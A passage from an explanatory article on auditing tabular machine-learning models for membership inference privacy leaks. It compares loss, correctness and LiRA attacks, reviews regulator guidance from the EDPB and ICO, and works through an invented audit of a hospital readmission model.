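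A successful attack needs checking too. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients from 2020 to 2024 and uses patients from 2025 as non-members. If treatment changed between the two periods, the model will do worse on the 2025 patients, and the attack will have an advantage even if the model hasn't memorised any patient. Splitting the table at random into members and non-members avoids this.

### What each attack adds to the two accuracies

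The correctness rule's advantage is the gap between training and test accuracy, so it adds nothing to what the developer already knows. If a report lists accuracies of 88% and 85%, a "membership advantage of 3 points" repeats the same result. A developer who passes a model because this advantage is small has done a useful check for overfitting but has not run a separate privacy test.

The loss attack can find differences that don't show up in the accuracies, because it uses the model's predicted probabilities. For a yes/no model, the auditor can skip modified entropy because it ranks records exactly as loss does. With three or more classes, modified entropy can reveal a difference that the loss attack misses. Maximum confidence is useful mainly for estimating what an outsider who does not know the outcome could achieve.

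If all these attacks have an advantage near zero on a large test set, the auditor can conclude that no single threshold on these scores separates members from non-members well, but a few unusual patients may still be exposed.

### Two opposite warnings

Pêra and colleagues warn that weak attacks may underestimate what a model leaks and so create a false sense of privacy, but they still recommend metric-based attacks for audits before release. The Purchase100 results support the warning, since the loss attack detected no leakage in a model where LiRA identified more than 4% of the members.

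Jebreel and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. In their critical review of thirteen attacks on neural-network classifiers, they argue that researchers have tested these attacks in settings that make them look more effective than they are, and that developers who rely on the results will sacrifice accuracy for protection they don't need. They add that even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences in healthcare. They set five criteria that an attack must meet simultaneously to count as a real threat, and tested 61 combinations of attack and dataset against them.

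| Condition | What it requires | How the attacks fared |
|---|---|---|
| C0: sensitive disclosure | The training data cover a whole population; people who match on the attributes the attacker knows do not differ in the secret one; the attacker's assumed knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its whole population |
| C1: no overfitting | Accuracy gap of at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
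| C2: competitive model | Accuracy on new records within 5% of the best published | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| C3: reliable inference | Some members found at an FPR near 0%, with a precision of at least 95% at a prior of 10% | 16 of 61 |
| C4: feasible computation | Low or moderate cost, which means at most one extra model | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all of C1 to C4. Two attacks on MNIST came closest. The one by Long and colleagues failed only on computation, because it needed 50 extra models, and the other failed only on reliability.

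These counts show that the research is a poor guide to the danger from well-trained models, but they are weaker evidence that such models are safe. An experiment on an overfitted model doesn't show how the attack would perform on a better one. Missing figures also count against the attacks. For example, LiRA met the reliability condition on the Texas100 hospital records, with a precision of about 97% at a prior of 10%, but the review had no training or test accuracy to check C1 and C2.

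C1 is also looser than it looks, because it passes a classifier that is right about 95% of its training records and 85% of new ones, against which the correctness rule has an advantage of 10 points. The review's likely defence, based on C3, is that at a prior of 10% the rule's precision against this classifier is only 11%, so it would be useless for showing that a particular person's record was in the training data. That is fair, but C1 was meant for deciding whether researchers had attacked a reasonable target, and a developer who used it as a pass mark for privacy would accept a measurable leak.

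C4 makes little sense for small tables, because an attacker can train hundreds of tree models on a few thousand rows with an ordinary computer.

Membership can be secret even when the data cover a whole population, contrary to the reasoning behind C0. A regional registry of HIV patients covers every patient in the region, but outsiders don't know who those patients are, so an attack that places someone in the registry reveals the diagnosis.

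The review advises developers to check their data against C0 first. If the data fail it, they should avoid protections that reduce accuracy. If the data meet it, they should prevent overfitting and change the risky features of the data, for example by training on a sample or replacing unusual values with artificial ones. This is a useful reminder for auditors to ask what membership would reveal before asking how well an attacker could infer it. The two warnings can both be right, because one concerns low scores on weak attacks and the other concerns the harm that follows from high scores.

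### What official bodies expect

The most detailed official statement is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. The Irish regulator had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and the EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that somebody could obtain personal data about the people in the training set, from the model itself or by querying it, should be insignificant "for any data subject", taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use.

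The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks developers could test against, but says that withstanding widely known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of "the resistance to those attacks". It says regulators should also consider how often, how widely and how well the developer tested, and that they may expect more from a model anyone can download than from one only employees can use.

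A claim of anonymity must hold "for any data subject", so the average advantage is the wrong measure for it, because a few fully exposed patients hardly change the average. The EDPB does not prescribe a remedy, but it asks regulators to check whether the developer took steps against overfitting and, "crucially", whether it used effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Neither is conclusive. Ideally, the developer's documents would also include the ratio of training records to model parameters and a report of who tested the model, when and how. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

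The UK regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (ICO, 2023) similarly advises that avoiding overfitting reduces the risk of privacy attacks but does not eliminate it, and that models that do not overfit can still be vulnerable. It also points out that support vector machines and k-nearest-neighbour models store some of their training records, so anyone who receives such a model receives those people's data without needing an attack.

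The ICO's *Information security and integrity* lists measures that the regulator expects organisations to take against membership inference, including preventing overfitting, limiting how many queries one person can make, monitoring queries for suspicious patterns and considering whether users need to see the model's confidence. It does not specify an attack to run or a score that a model must reach, so an organisation cannot meet these expectations just by reporting a low advantage.

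Jebreel and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, treats membership inference as a possible violation of the confidentiality of training data, and they cite the ICO for the same view. This classification concerns successful attacks and gives an auditor no rule for interpreting a failed one.

### Cheaper checks for tree models

Running LiRA on every candidate model takes a lot of computation, so Preen and Smith propose two filters that find risky tree models without attacking them. An auditor applies the first before training and the second after.

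The first filter is their set of rules about risky settings. All the rules for XGBoost require trees more than three levels deep, combined with enough trees and small enough groups of records in the leaves, so a model with trees of three levels or fewer never triggers a warning. But the researchers tested depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, so the limit is three only because that is about halfway between 2 and 5.

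The rules were more than 90% accurate on average, but calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so the share of risky settings they found is more informative. For XGBoost, they identified 78% to 94% of the riskiest fifth of settings, depending on the table. Of the settings they marked as risky, 76% to 92% belonged to that fifth.

The second filter borrows three checks that secure research facilities have long applied to published statistics:

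- The model should have at least ten fewer parameters than training records. An XGBoost model with 100 trees of six levels can have 6,300 branching points, far too many for 3,000 patients.
- Every training record should share its prediction with a minimum number of others, k. A patient who alone receives a certain probability stands out.
- The model should never be almost certain. No class should receive a probability below k divided by the number of training records, which for k = 10 and 3,000 patients is 0.33%.

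Preen and Smith compared these checks with LiRA's results on every combination of table, algorithm and settings they tested. LiRA also found some risk in 93% to 99% of the models that failed all three checks, depending on the measure. However, only about half of the models in which LiRA found a risk had failed all three.

The standard for "some risk" was low, because any value above zero counted, and even random guessing usually finds a few members at an FPR of 1%. A stricter test compares the 0.1% of records that LiRA ranked most likely to be members with the 0.1% it ranked least likely. The share of members differed significantly between these two groups in 90% of the models that failed the checks, but also in more than 55% of those that passed. The checks are therefore a good basis for rejecting a model but a poor one for releasing it. Preen and Smith compare a pass to the "not proven"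 verdict available in some courts, and want models that pass to be tested with a full attack.

### An audit of 5,000 patients

Suppose a hospital has a table of 5,000 patients and wants to publish a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. It trains XGBoost, with 100 trees of at most three levels, on 3,000 patients chosen at random. The other 2,000 are not used to train the model or choose its settings, because a patient who influenced the settings is no longer a clean non-member. The model passes the first filter. It also passes the check on parameters, because it has at most 700 branching points. The results below are invented.

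The model correctly classifies 2,580 training patients (86%) and 1,680 new patients (84%), a gap of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, which accounts for sampling error in the accuracy on new patients, is 0.4 to 3.6 points.

The auditor then splits both groups by outcome. Among patients who were readmitted, the model is correct for 180 of 450 members (40%) and 84 of 300 new patients (28%). Among the others, it is correct for 94% of both groups. Nearly all of the gap comes from the readmitted patients, against whom the correctness rule has an advantage of 12 points, give or take about 5. The overall accuracies hid this because only 15% of patients were readmitted.

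The auditor next compares the shares of members and new patients whose loss falls below each threshold. The largest difference is at a loss of 0.15, where the model gives the true outcome a probability of 86%. At that threshold, 52% of members and 45% of new patients have a lower loss, an advantage of 7 points. If both groups had the same loss distribution, chance would produce a best advantage above 3.5 points only about one time in twenty with this many patients. The model therefore tends to give the true outcome a higher probability for members. The accuracies don't show this difference because most of these predictions were correct in both groups.

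To find patients whom one shared threshold misses, the auditor runs LiRA, a per-record attack, with 256 reference models, each trained on a random 3,000 of the 5,000 rows. Reusing the hospital's own table somewhat overstates how well the attack would work for an outsider. The auditor sets the threshold so that the attack flags two of the 2,000 new patients, an FPR of 0.1%. At that threshold it flags 27 of the 3,000 members, or 0.9%. At the same FPR, the loss attack flags three members, the number expected from guessing.

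A test like Preen and Smith's can show whether finding 27 members was more than luck. In this table, where 60% of patients are members, someone picking at random would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of finding 27 members before making a third mistake. But the attack had to find at least 12 members for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it had found 11, nearly four times as many as guessing would, the auditor could not have told the leak from chance.

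The results so far pool all patients. Before looking at any scores, the auditor lists the 250 patients with rare diagnoses, 150 of whom are members. The auditor then loosens the threshold to an FPR of 1% to have enough cases to compare. At that threshold, LiRA flags 120 members and 20 new patients.

| Patients | Members flagged | New patients flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diagnosis | 45 of 150 (30%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 24 points |
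| All others | 75 of 2,850 (2.6%) | 14 of 1,900 (0.7%) | 1.9 points |

The pooled advantage is only 3 points, but it is 24 points for patients with rare diagnoses. The attack also wrongly labels more non-members in this group as members, with a false positive rate of 6% instead of the 1% the auditor set. The 6% is a rough estimate because it is based on only six people. The hospital could merge rare diagnoses into broader groups and retrain, but it would have to repeat the audit because a new training run may expose different patients.

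The auditor still has to work out what an attacker could conclude about one person, which depends on the attack's precision at a realistic prior. Suppose an employer wants to know whether job applicants have been in hospital. If the town has 60,000 adults and 3,000 of them are in the training data, the prior is 5%.

| Attack | TPR | FPR | Precision, prior 50% | Precision, prior 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
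| Correctness rule | 86% | 84% | 51% | 5.1% |
| Loss, best threshold | 52% | 45% | 54% | 5.7% |
| LiRA, 1% FPR | 4% | 1% | 80% | 17% |
| LiRA, 1% FPR, rare diagnoses only | 30% | 6% | 83% | 21% |
| LiRA, 0.1% FPR | 0.9% | 0.1% | 90% | 32% |

The employer learns almost nothing from the first two attacks. With the strictest version of LiRA, a flagged applicant is six times as likely as an average one to have been a patient. The precision of 32% is far below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require, but it could be enough for the employer to reject someone. The test produced only two false positives, so the true FPR could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36%, which puts the precision between 12% and 80%. The calculation also assumes that the model treats townspeople who were never in hospital like the 2,000 patients in the test. The auditor would need records of those townspeople to check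 this.

The results so far cover only the attacks the auditor tried. If the hospital needs a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, it has to train the model with differential privacy. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ, no attack could on average find more than about eight of the 3,000 members at an FPR of 0.1%, or exceed a precision of 12.5% at a prior of 5%. Differential privacy usually lowers accuracy, and the loss may be large with only 3,000 training records.

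The auditor should still attack the private model, because a software mistake can void the guarantee. Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1 and LiRA again finds 27 members with two false positives. The TPR is nine times the FPR, but the guarantee allows at most 2.7 times. This is suspicious but doesn't prove a violation, since a true FPR of 0.36% would bring the ratio within the limit. The hospital can settle the question by retraining on new random splits and repeating the attack, because ε describes the training procedure, not one particular model.
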